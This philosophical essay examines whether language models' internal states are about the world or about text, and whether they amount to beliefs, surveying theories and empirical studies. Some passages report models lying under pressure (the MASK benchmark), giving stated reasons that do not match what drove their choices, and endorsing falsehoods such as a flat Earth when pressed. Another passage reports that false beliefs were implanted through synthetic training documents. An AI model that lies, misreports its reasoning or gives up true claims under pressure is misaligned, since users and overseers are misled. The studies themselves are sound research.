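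To make the question definite, suppose researchers find a pattern of activations that appears when a text turns to what lies south of Rwanda, and that makes "Burundi" more probable. The state's content, meaning what it represents, could be either of these:

- Burundi is south of Rwanda.
- The word "Burundi" tends to follow words such as "south of Rwanda".

As things are, the state is true whether it is about geography or about text. But suppose again that nearly every book puts Uganda south of Rwanda, so that training produces a state that makes "Uganda" probable instead. That state is false if it is about geography, and the model is in the same position as the schoolgirl who learned from those books. If it is about text, it is true, and the model has made no mistake. So we have to decide what a model's states are about before we can say whether it has a false belief about Africa, or any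 belief about Africa.

### The octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system that learns only from text cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. The paper imagines two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

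The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it can't build the catapult. But B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that. A may well be satisfied, because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A. She has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, but the octopus has nothing useful to send.

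Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which generated the response "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's assistants give sensible advice about bears. A defender of the argument can say that these assistants were trained on a great deal of text about bears, while the octopus had only two people's messages. But the defender then concedes that more text helps with a task that, according to Bender and Koller, requires mapping words onto real things.

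Bender and Koller's definition of meaning also limits what their argument shows. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to convey, and understanding as working out the intention from the expression. A system could lack understanding in this sense and still have internal states about the islands. For example, if the cable crackled before every storm, the octopus could learn to track the islands' weather without understanding a word.

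Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view on what the octopus can represent, but they point out that a sufficiently capable reader could form hypotheses about what produced the messages, much as scientists infer microscopic causes from what they can observe. They admit there is little direct evidence of language models doing this. Bender and Koller think that reconstructing people's intentions is hopeless without a way to form and test hypotheses about them. But the octopus can test its hypotheses when they affect which messages it should expect, since each new message can contradict its prediction. If the islands were a mirror image of what it supposed, with left and right exchanged throughout, the messages might never reveal it.

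### Causes and information

On causal theories of content, a state represents whatever causes it in the right way. This explains why a photograph shows one identical twin and not the other, though it resembles both equally. The Burundi state is a difficult case because words in the prompt trigger it, rather than the country itself. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the causal chain is just longer, since Burundi's position affected what people wrote and their writing shaped the model's weights. *The Vector Grounding Problem* makes a similar point about people, who learn about quarks and ancient cities through books and instruments. It acknowledges, though, that a language model depends on such chains for everything.

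The long causal chain allows the state to represent the country but doesn't show that it does, because the state could instead represent another link in the chain, such as the words. The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed a way to decide which cause a thought is about. Zebras make people think of zebras, but so do mules with painted stripes. Painted mules have this effect only because zebras do, and not the other way round, so Fodor concludes that the thought is about zebras.

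By this test, the Burundi state seems to be about text. The country affects the model only through text, and if everyone started using "Burundi" for a different country, a model trained on their writing would use the word that way too. But by the same reasoning, a person's thought of a zebra would be about the light in her eyes, since zebras affect her only through that light. One answer is that no particular pattern of light is needed to produce the thought, because a zebra looks different from every angle. A defender of the model can likewise say that no particular wording is needed to produce the Burundi state.

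Informational theories require a state to be good evidence for what it represents. Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that p only if the probability of p, given the state and certain background conditions, is 1. Others require only that the state make p more probable. Goldstein and Levinstein take successful probes as evidence that models' internal states meet this kind of condition, but a state can carry information about several things at once.

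Suppose that nine writers each say which of two countries is further south. Each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and a model's state follows the majority. The majority will be right about 90% of the time. A tenth writer with the same reliability will agree with it with probability

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

So the state matches the geography better than it matches what the next writer will say. This is a good reply to the view that a state formed by predicting text must match text better than it matches the world.

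But the state perfectly indicates what most of the nine writers said, which is also a fact about text. It cannot carry more information about the geography than their nine statements together contain, since they are its only source. A theory on which a state represents whatever it carries the most information about would therefore imply that this state represents the text. It would also imply that seeing a zebra represents the light in the eye rather than the zebra, which suggests that the amount of information is the wrong criterion.

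### Structure

A map represents a region partly because distances on the paper mirror distances on the ground. Structural theories extend this idea to the mind, so that a set of states represents a set of things if the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things. To represent Burundi, a model would need not only a state for Burundi but also states for Rwanda, Uganda and other nearby countries, all standing in the right relations to one another.

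Goldstein and Levinstein describe 2022 experiments in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether GPT-3 had concepts with this kind of structure. Patel and Pavlick gave the model grids of 0s containing a single 1, along with a few examples that named the direction of the 1. GPT-3 could then name the direction in grids of other sizes. When the examples covered only northerly and easterly positions, it could also name southerly and westerly ones. It also adapted when the researchers rotated the grids so that the direction words no longer matched their usual positions.

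They did something similar with colours, which computers specify with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. GPT-3 had learned from text alone, but after seeing examples that paired such numbers with shades of red, it could also match numbers to shades of blue. To check that GPT-3 was not just repeating pairs from its training text, the researchers rotated the space of colours, which changes every pair but preserves the relations between colours. They compared this with shuffling the colours at random, which destroys those relations.

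These experiments are good evidence that text can teach a model how directions or colours relate to one another. The rotated grids also illustrate that the same structure can fit the world in more than one way, which is a weakness of structural theories. GPT-3 needed examples to connect its system of directions to a grid, and different examples connected it differently. Similarly, a set of states that mirrors the map of Africa fits equally well if north and south are swapped. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone may not be enough, and suggest combining it with other conditions.

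The structure of a model's internal map also doesn't show whether the map represents a place or only descriptions of it. A model trained on Tolkien's novels could have an excellent internal map on which the Shire lies north-west of Mordor. Neither place exists, so the map can represent only what Tolkien wrote. The model's map of central Africa might likewise represent only what people wrote, even though they were describing a real place.

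### What did training select the state for?

According to teleosemantic theories, the content of the Burundi state depends on why training kept the weights that produce it. A critic can therefore grant that a model trained to predict text has states that track geography, and still argue that those states are about text because training selected them for matching text.

The small, dark, moving things that a toad snaps at are mostly flies, although it will also snap at a pellet. The comparison with the model goes like this:

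| | Toad | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| What the process favours | More offspring | Lower log loss |
| What triggers the state | Something small, dark and moving | Words about what lies south of Rwanda |
| What is usually behind it | A fly | Burundi's position |
| What the state produces | A snap | A high probability for "Burundi" |

Evolution kept the toad's state because toads that had it left more offspring, but nobody thinks the state is about offspring. So a state need not be about whatever the process that shaped it favours. A critic who infers that the Burundi state is about tokens, just because training rewarded predicting tokens, is again confusing the goal with the means.

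But selection does not settle what the toad's state is about. Karen Neander argued that its function is to respond to things that are small, dark and moving, so a toad that snaps at a pellet has represented the pellet correctly. On Ruth Millikan's view, the state is about what the snap needs to benefit the toad, which is food, so the same toad has made a mistake. The history of the species fits both answers, since a toad that tracked either small, dark, moving things or food would have caught the same meals as long as such things were nearly always flies.

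The toad's state responds to objects only by responding to light, yet Neander takes it to represent the objects. Words and geography go together in much the same way in the training text, so it is unclear whether her approach implies that the model's state represents the words or the geography behind them. Millikan's approach seems to give less support to the view that the state represents geography. A fly feeds the toad regardless of what anyone believes about it, but a high probability for "Burundi" lowers the model's loss only if the next token is "Burundi", so training rewards the wrong answer when the books are wrong.

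A defender of geographical content can reply that this explains each of the model's successes separately but not what they have in common. Suppose the same state helps the model predict a sentence in an atlas, a French quiz and a lorry driver's list of border posts. These texts share few words, but Burundi's position influenced all of them, which explains why one state could help with all three. If the state appears only after one familiar phrase, however, a fact about that phrase is enough to explain why the state helps. So some states may be about geography and others about text. Researchers could test a state by altering it while the model reads the driver's list and checking whether the predicted border posts change.

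A model needs less storage if it can use one fact to predict many kinds of text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* gives a more general reason to expect internal states that track geography. Minimising the loss on the next token is mathematically equivalent to compressing text as efficiently as possible, and Mollo and Millière expect the most efficient compression to reflect the causes that produced the text. They present this expectation as the more controversial part of their case and think it probably holds only in limited domains.

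Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, which is less helpful here because the lists of moves it was trained on could not be wrong about the board, whereas texts could be wrong about where Burundi is. They even describe the game's rules as "essentially a kind of language".

The case that the state is about geography is stronger after post-training that rewards factual accuracy, since training then keeps the state partly because "Burundi" is the right answer. Mollo and Millière extend this argument to other standards that raters use, such as whether an answer helps someone or causes harm, which also depend on more than wording. They even suggest that a few examples in a prompt can set the model a task about the world, and so give some of its activations the temporary function of tracking the world.

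Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that teleosemantics got its credibility from animal cases. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, whereas training selects a language model for producing adequate language, and human raters supply the connection with the world. This difference is real, but I don't think an indirect link between the facts and the reward is a problem in itself, as long as the reward still depends on the facts.

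Cojocariu holds that an organism's experience connects it with the world before language does. A child who learns the word "cat" already knows cats from meeting them, and text cannot provide that experience. On this view, no amount of training on text would be enough to connect a model with the world, and no verbal test could detect what was missing. This is more a rival theory of content than an objection to applying the theory discussed here.

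Adding images does not automatically make a model's internal states about the world either. Goldstein and Levinstein note that objections based on a lack of perception do not apply to models that accept images. But according to *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a model trained on images might represent only patterns of pixels, unless training selected its states for tracking something beyond those patterns. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Mollo and Millière give more promising examples, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects what the system perceives with what it does and whether it succeeds.

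One reader of the post objected that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide a machine successfully. If tuning gives a language model's states content, it should do the same for a controller's. Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they say that having states with content does not entail having a mind. But if even a simple controller can have states with content, a model could have a state about Burundi without believing anything.

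### The human picture of the world

The state could instead be about what people think. Writers put "Burundi" because they believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda, so their beliefs cause the text more directly than the country does. The theorem of Liu and colleagues fits this view, since the hidden variables that a good predictor recovers under the theorem are human concepts, such as topics and sentiments. Some results on colour words fit it too. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, in which the relations among a text-only model's colour terms partly matched people's judgements of which colours look alike, and those judgements depend on human eyes as well as light.

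But copying a picture is different from representing the picture. A photocopy of a map of Burundi is still a map of Burundi, and the schoolgirl's belief is about the country even though she took it from an atlas. If a model's state is about opinion, it should change when the opinion changes and the facts do not. The truth direction in Gemma that reversed during role-play may be such a state. A state that stayed the same while the model imitated writers who disagreed about Burundi would be a better candidate for one about geography. The calculations about experts and popular writers showed that a model can benefit from keeping track of both facts and opinions.

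In their 2026 post, Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's states might have "alien" contents, which match no human concept. Training might favour a category that helps with prediction but has no name. Similarly, the category a toad uses to pick out flies may not quite match either "fly" or "small dark moving thing". If the Burundi state has alien contents, neither of the two sentences proposed for it would be an accurate translation.

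### Libraries and photocopiers

Farrell and Gopnik describe language models as cultural technologies, which suggests that the models are more like libraries than like people. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) turned this comparison into a theory, "bibliotechnism", of how a model's output could have meaning even if the model has no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this theory, a model's words get their meaning from human writing, as a photocopy's words do. A photocopied page from a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because a person wrote the original, even if someone made the copy by accident.

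Unlike a photocopier, however, language models constantly produce new sentences. If a program chose words at random according to how common they are, any sentence it produced would be an accident, like sand blown into the shape of writing. Lederman and Mahowald answer that large models copy more than words and are also sensitive to whether their training text makes sense, since a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. This sensitivity connects the words of a new sentence closely enough to give it a borrowed meaning, even if the sentence is false.

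Names that a model invents are harder to explain. When GPT-4 was asked to choose a historical figure and describe that person under an invented name, it wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a pamphlet criticising the French monarchy and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody in the training text had used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the reference could come from human feedback or from the intentions of developers, users or readers, and find difficulties with each. For example, the user's intentions don't seem necessary, because the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if the prompt had been generated at random. They explore interpretationism as a solution, which would allow the model itself to have beliefs and intentions.

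The example may not require this. Robespierre was not the only revolutionary writer to die at that time, so the description alone does not single him out. If the name refers to him, something in the model must have determined that, and perhaps nothing did. To test this, one could run GPT-4 many times from the end of the passage and ask who Marion Starlight was. If it sometimes named Robespierre and sometimes his ally Saint-Just, it probably had not chosen either when it wrote the description.

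### Do a model's words mean anything?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that these outputs have even borrowed meaning. They argue that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has the right kind of intentions, and that language models do not have such intentions.

In one of Hattangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she is talking about the equipment. Hattangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, her intention helps to determine what she said, even though her listeners understood it differently. Similarly, "There is something in the boot" can be about footwear or the back of a car, depending on which variety of English the speaker intends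 to use. They extend the point to all words, because any string of sounds could have had a different meaning.

A common reply is that speakers can defer to their community. Someone who never met Aristotle can still refer to him, so perhaps a model can refer to bats in the same way. Hattangadi and Schoubye answer that when a word is ambiguous, deference works only in special cases. For example, Sita can report that someone said a bat was stuck in the window without knowing which kind of bat they meant. But it would be very strange for her to assert that a bat is stuck there if she had neither kind in mind.

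Their claim that models lack the right intentions is harder to defend. They say that models learn only from text and so have no information about the things words refer to. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments that decoded the positions of cities from a model's activations. A model's activations at the word "bat" could also help settle which bat is meant, since they depend on whether the earlier text was about caves or cricket, and they affect what the model writes next. These activations may not amount to an intention, but showing that they don't requires an account of what such states are about.

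A model's internal states could be about something in the world, such as Burundi, even if the sentences they help produce are meaningless. Goldstein and Levinstein compare the model to a person who pronounces French sentences without knowing any French. It is debatable whether her words mean anything, but she certainly has beliefs.

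## Do these states do the work that beliefs do?

A thermostat has a state that tracks the truth about a room's temperature and controls the heating, yet few people would say that the thermostat believes the room is cold. So a language model could have states that are about Burundi and help it write about Burundi, without believing anything.

### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a state inside a language model belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard more or less fully. Herrmann and Levinstein apply them to activations, since researchers can read and alter everything inside a model.

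A state is accurate if it usually marks claims correctly on subjects we would expect the model to know. It passes if it does this across a long list of common facts, marking "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Penguins can fly" as false. It fails if it does no better than chance. The list can't include claims such as "humans have free will", because nobody knows how to score the answers. Similarly, someone trying to interpret a speaker of an unknown language should start with remarks about whether it is raining before trying ones about monetary policy.

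Herrmann and Levinstein ask for accuracy because true beliefs are supposed to explain why a model performs well. They considered asking only that beliefs be reasonable given the training text, which would be fairer to a model trained on geography books that were wrong about Uganda, but reasonableness is much harder to test. They would rather use true beliefs to find the state, then use that state to look for false beliefs.

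Coherence means that the state treats related sentences consistently. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same situation, so a coherent state gives them the same mark. A state that marked "Seven is larger than two" as true and "Two is smaller than seven" as false would be incoherent. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but the probabilities a state gives to the two answers should add up to 1.

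Uniformity means that researchers can read the state in the same way whatever the subject. A truth direction meets this standard if it works for both comparisons of numbers and locations of cities. It fails if it works only for numbers, or if it points the opposite way for cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the standard is partly for the researchers' convenience. If a model tracked the truth by a different method for each subject, they would say that it has beliefs in some sense but no single state that represents them. They also expect that better tools could reveal uniformity where today's probes find none. Uniformity is therefore a good requirement for a method of measuring beliefs, but an odd one for belief itself, since whether Sydney thinks there is beer in the fridge does not depend on how good brain scanners are.

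The standard of use requires the model to rely on the state when deciding what to write, as an agent relies on a belief. Suppose a user is going out in the rain and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers alter the activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. The state meets the standard if the model now recommends the newspaper. If it still recommends the umbrella for the same reason as before, it probably wasn't relying on the state.

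This standard is hard to test because the effect of changing a belief depends on other things, such as what the model is trying to do. If researchers change a model's representation of the word "people" from plural to singular, they can expect "is" to become more likely and "are" less likely. But a model that is trying to inform someone and a model that is trying to deceive him would write different things, even though both would do better with true beliefs. In the interventions on truth directions, researchers mostly asked a model to label a sentence as true or false, which is a much narrower task than giving advice about the rain.

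### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that a state could do fairly well on all four standards and still not be a belief. Their main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled for some practical purpose. For instance, a treasurer who thinks a grant will probably arrive may still plan the year's budget as if it won't.

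Her assumption guides what she does, and it has to fit with the other assumptions in her budget. But unlike a belief, which responds to evidence, it can change when only the stakes change. If running out of money would do little harm, she would plan on receiving the grant, even though her evidence was the same.

Friedman and Duede argue that probes are too crude to distinguish belief from acceptance, because a state of acceptance could match the labels "true" and "false" just as well as a belief could. They have a similar worry about people with fragmented beliefs, who rely on different beliefs in different situations. A probe tested in one kind of situation would miss this. They propose watching what a model does in many situations while varying the evidence and the stakes separately.

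Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use already requires some behavioural evidence, because applying it involves checking whether the output changes. The objection is therefore more a reason to run a wider range of tests than an alternative to their standards. It does count against relying on a probe alone to decide whether a model has beliefs.

### Can a predictor act on its beliefs?

Friedman and Duede report that the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein find the recent evidence unclear on whether language models meet the standard of use.

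In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein gives a reason for doubt that does not depend on experiments. An agent considers what each action would achieve and picks the one that best satisfies her desires, given her beliefs, whereas a language model picks a description of an action because that description is likely to come next. He argues that these two methods cannot always lead to the same choice.

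Suppose that two horses, Ajax and Bella, are in the same race and that a model is unsure which of three forecasts is right.

| Forecast | Probability that it is right | Ajax wins | Bella wins | One of the two wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Suppose too that the model's probability for each answer matches its probability for the forecast behind it, and that the software always outputs the most likely answer. If a user asks about Ajax, the model answers 30%, because that answer has a probability of 0.4 and the other answers have 0.3 each. It answers 40% for Bella. But the second and third forecasts both put the chance that one of the two horses wins at 30%, so that answer has a probability of 0.6 and the model gives it. The model has then given Bella a 40% chance of winning, but only a 30% chance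 that Bella or Ajax wins.

A bookmaker could exploit this. At these prices, the model would pay $30 for a bet that returns $100 if Ajax wins and $40 for the same bet on Bella. It would also sell, for $30, a bet that requires it to pay $100 if either horse wins. The payouts cancel out however the race ends, so the model loses $40.

A person with the same doubts would average the forecasts. For Ajax she would get

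0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21%

and for Bella 25%. Her figure for the two together would be 46%, which is the sum of the others, so nobody could make this combination of bets against her.

Choices between actions can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that a model gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking A, B, C, and 0.2 each to the rankings B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. If it always picks the more probable answer, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, because each of these has a probability of 0.6. Someone could then charge it a small fee for each swap until it was back with the option it started with. Sampling answers in proportion to their probabilities is worse, because the model will then sometimes give opposite answers to the same question.

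Goldstein thinks this also undermines the search for beliefs among a model's activations. In his view, a state is a belief partly because it combines with desires to determine how valuable each action seems. If a model selects its output by probability alone, even a perfectly coherent internal state does not have that role.

But choosing the most likely token is only the last step, and it leaves open how the model works out which token that is. Suppose the model writes out the three forecasts and averages them before it answers. Once the calculation is on the page, the most likely next token is "21", which is also what the person would say. Training that scores forecasts against results, with a strictly proper penalty, would favour the same answer. In both cases the model no longer divides its probability among the rival forecasts when it answers, so the example does not apply. Goldstein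 argues that a good predictor would still divide its probability, because this is the best way to match its training text and because of how developers train such networks. These arguments are more convincing for a base model than for one trained to reason about forecasts.

His result also concerns ideal rationality, which people do not achieve either. He suggests that models might fall below the minimum coherence that belief requires. Whether they do depends on how incoherent they are in practice.

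### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder measured this in nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in three settings. In the first, the model decided whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf and judged whether a certain player was secretly the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each setting had 500 cases, and the model answered 16 different questions about each case.

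Three questions were about how likely something was, and thirteen called for a decision. Twelve of the decisions came with explicit stakes. One version stated that missing a case would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, so the model should act whenever the probability is above 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. Other versions described the same choice as a bet or simply gave the threshold. The thresholds were 5%, 10%, 20% and 33%. A model that puts a patient's chance of kidney disease at 15% should therefore order the test at the two lower thresholds and not at the two higher ones, however the question is worded.

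Smolin and Wilder then looked for a single number, z, that could account for all the answers about a case. For each decision they assumed that

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The researchers estimated α and β for each question and required β to be positive, so that a higher z always makes the model more likely to act. They inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

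For the most capable models, these predictions put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. They also remained accurate when the researchers estimated the formula in two settings and applied it in the third. In the best models, the probability the model stated when asked had over 90% of the predictive power of z. Weaker models were much less predictable and more affected by wording. They often required a higher probability before acting if the decision was presented as a bet.

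These results bear on both earlier objections. Goldstein's argument would lead us to expect answers that do not fit together, but in capable models they mostly do. Friedman and Duede wanted to see what happens when the stakes change. Here a single value of z predicted the model's decisions at four levels of stakes, and the model acted more readily when a missed case would be worse, which is how a credence behaves. If the model had merely accepted that the patient was ill or healthy, z should have shifted with the stakes.

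A hospital's risk calculator could also pass this test if someone gave it a rule for each threshold, but the language models passed it in three unrelated settings, from written descriptions, without anyone supplying the rules. For an interpretationist, this is direct evidence of belief. A representationalist would want to know what inside the model corresponds to z, which the study does not try to find. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

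### Stated reasons and actual ones

People expect a believer to be able to explain a decision, at least roughly. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether the reasons models give match what drives their choices, using four families of models, each with and without extended reasoning. In one task, the model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how reliably patients take it. Neither drug was better on all four. The model had to pick the one that would do more for patients over five years and name the factor that mattered most. Similar tasks concerned public policy and software.

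From 400 such problems per task, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to each factor. They then used the weights to predict its choices on 100 new problems. The predictions were right 80.4% of the time, but the factor that the model named had the largest estimated weight only 61.0% of the time. This second figure ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano without extended reasoning on the software task to 85% for GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning on the policy task.

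Some of these mismatches are harmless, because two factors can matter almost equally. Where one factor clearly dominated, the models named a different one in only 11% of cases. But the rest seem to be errors. In 314 cases where the named factor and the estimated one differed, the researchers removed each in turn from the description. Removing the estimated factor changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the named one.

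Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have beliefs only in a weak sense that is local to each kind of decision. They may not have measured beliefs at all, because the weight someone gives to safety usually shows what that person wants. Here the weight reflects a belief about what helps patients over five years, but only because the prompt fixed the goal.

Smolin and Wilder found that capable models report their own degree of belief well. This finding and Freedman and Toni's can both be true, despite their apparent disagreement about self-knowledge, because someone can know how confident she is without knowing which piece of evidence persuaded her. Freedman and Toni also used small models, and small models in Smolin and Wilder's study reported their beliefs poorly too.

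### Beliefs under pressure

Unlike these two studies, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) pressed models to contradict their own answers. Its purpose was to measure lying, which first required a definition of belief. The researchers define a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing is pushing it to deceive, provided that the answer is consistent. They asked each question three times and, for yes-or-no claims, added two indirect questions about related details. If the answers conflicted, they recorded that the model had no belief on the matter and therefore could not lie about it. Larger models passed these checks more often.

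The researchers then gave the model a reason to contradict itself, for instance by asking it to write a public statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass. Ten leading models of the time asserted the opposite of their earlier answers in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of cases. Afterwards, the researchers asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, using a prompt designed to remove the pressure. Its answers matched their verdicts 83.6% of the time.

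Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, interpret a similar change of answer differently. They call a belief "core" if many other beliefs depend on it. People tend to keep such beliefs even when they cannot answer an argument against them. For example, a person who loses a debate with a clever sceptic still thinks that 2 + 2 = 4.

The researchers chose five candidate beliefs: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution happened, that astronauts landed on the Moon, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. All of the models rejected the false alternative at first. The researchers then tried up to 20 kinds of pressure in one conversation, without offering any evidence about the claim. Some of the pressure was emotional. After a user asked DeepSeek Reasoner to be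 vulnerable and stop hiding behind its training data, it replied, "The Earth is flat." Other kinds were philosophical, such as the argument that a model has only statistics from its training text and so cannot really know anything.

Every model gave way at some point. The newer ones often resisted appeals to friendship and trust, but not the philosophical arguments. They conceded that their confidence was only a product of training, applied this to the claim in question, and then gave up the claim. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models treated these claims as open to debate, defending them until they ran out of replies and then withdrawing them.

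The criterion was strict, though. They ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if, in any run, it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement. They did not test people with the same conversations. A philosophy student who had conceded each step of a sceptical argument might also say she was suspending judgement about the Moon landings while still believing they happened.

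Both groups saw models assert under pressure what they had denied without it. By Ren and colleagues' definition, the answer given without pressure is the belief and the later one is a lie. For Sokol and colleagues, the later answer is evidence that the first was never a core belief. To decide between these readings, we need to know what the model does once the pressure is off. If a woman tells a friend that the Earth is flat because he begs her to, and then plans a flight around the world, she has not changed her mind. GPT-4o's admissions that it had lied are evidence of this kind. Sokol and colleagues excluded answers that a model openly presented as hypothetical, but they acknowledge that a model could be playing along without saying so.

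Sokol and colleagues' results are also compatible with Smolin and Wilder's, because opinions can fit together well at any one time and still be easy to change. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately left stability over time out of their standards. They thought it might be reasonable to require some stability within a conversation, but that the philosophy and the measurement methods were too undeveloped to say how much. But anyone who agrees with Friedman and Duede that beliefs stay the same across contexts unless the evidence changes should count the capitulations against belief in general, not only against core belief.

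Training provides a different test of stability because it changes what a model asserts in every conversation. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues trained models on artificial documents that presented a false claim as fact. The models often applied the claim to questions several steps removed from it, kept to it when challenged, and represented it internally as they represent things they had learned in the ordinary way. But claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were easier to dislodge, and probes could tell them apart from genuine knowledge. This suggests that what a model has already learned offers some resistance to a claim that conflicts with much of it. Such resistance is part of what Sokol and colleagues looked for in conversation and did not find.

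### Whose beliefs?

Whether a model's belief is stable depends partly on whether the believer is the network or the individual conversation. A model that has agreed in one conversation that the Earth is flat will normally say in the next that it is round, because its weights have not changed. If the network is the believer, it believed throughout that the Earth is round, but if each conversation is a separate believer, the first gave up that belief and the second held it all along.

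Smolin and Wilder tried to measure how much the choice matters. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason in writing about each case five separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped predict decisions made after another, though usually less well than answers given after the same piece. It is as if several doctors with the same training had each thought about a patient alone, sharing most of their medical knowledge but forming their own opinions of the case.

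Goldstein also considers the conversation a better candidate for an agent than the underlying model. His bookmaker succeeds by asking about the horses in separate conversations. Within a single conversation, the model has access to its earlier answers of 30% for Ajax and 40% for Bella, so it can answer 70% for one or the other winning. He therefore allows that a conversation might amount to an agent even if the underlying model does not, though that agent would last only as long as the conversation.

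The third candidate is the character that a model plays. When a user tells an assistant to play a conspiracy theorist, the character believes that the Moon landing was staged, in the same sense that Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer. Whether anything believes it in a fuller sense depends on what is playing the character, and why.

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, adopts Dennett's view that a system has beliefs if ascribing them is the best practical way to predict what it does. He chooses this view partly because it is generous to machines. He asked ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, about the wedding of the novelist Honoré de Balzac, who married in the Ukrainian town of Berdychiv. The model named the town. It also said that Balzac was not in Rome that day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a reader called Sally who wanted to see where her favourite author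 got married should go there. Frankish argues that nobody could have predicted all these answers without supposing that the model believed Balzac was married in Berdychiv. By the same test, it has millions of other beliefs.

Desires are more of a problem for Frankish. Dennett's method is to ascribe the desires a system ought to have given its needs, but a chatbot has no needs that informing or comforting anyone would satisfy. Yet beliefs don't explain behaviour without desires. Frankish therefore ascribes just one desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives messages and has to produce replies that would count as cooperative in a human conversation, meaning informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Users can change the rules, for instance by asking for fiction. Similarly, we can predict a chess computer's moves by supposing that it wants to play chess, without supposing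 that it enjoys the game. Frankish calls language models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have plenty of beliefs and hardly any desires.

This is about the minimum that would satisfy Stalnaker's requirement that belief and desire go together. It also explains role play and some cases in which a model gives in to a user. If the user has changed the rules so that truth no longer matters, "The Earth is flat" can be a good move for a player that believes the Earth is round. When a model plays a conspiracy theorist, the opinions it expresses would then belong to the character, while the belief that the Earth is round would belong to whatever is playing. Frankish thinks the player is a particular running copy of the model, because an abstract model cannot cause anything, though he adds that one might argue it is the shorter-lived activity of a single chat.

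He also considers whether the player might have beliefs only about sentences, for example that "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a good thing to write when the rules require truth. He suspects that describing the player this way would predict the same replies as saying it has beliefs about Balzac, in which case his theory gives no reason to prefer either description. Anyone who thinks there is a fact about whether a model's states concern the world or text would disagree with him.

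The single desire suits the chatbots of 2024 better than it suits systems that use tools. Frankish ascribes more desires to people because they do much besides talk, and the rest of their behaviour makes sense only if they want other things. By that standard, we may ascribe further desires to a system that searches the web, writes files and runs programs to finish a task, as long as doing so helps us predict what it does.

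The philosopher David Chalmers uses the term *quasi-belief* to let people make use of such predictions without concluding that a model has a mind. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. This leaves open whether the system actually has the belief. Dennett's theory leaves little more to settle, but a representationalist can accept that a model has any number of quasi-beliefs and still look for the states behind them.

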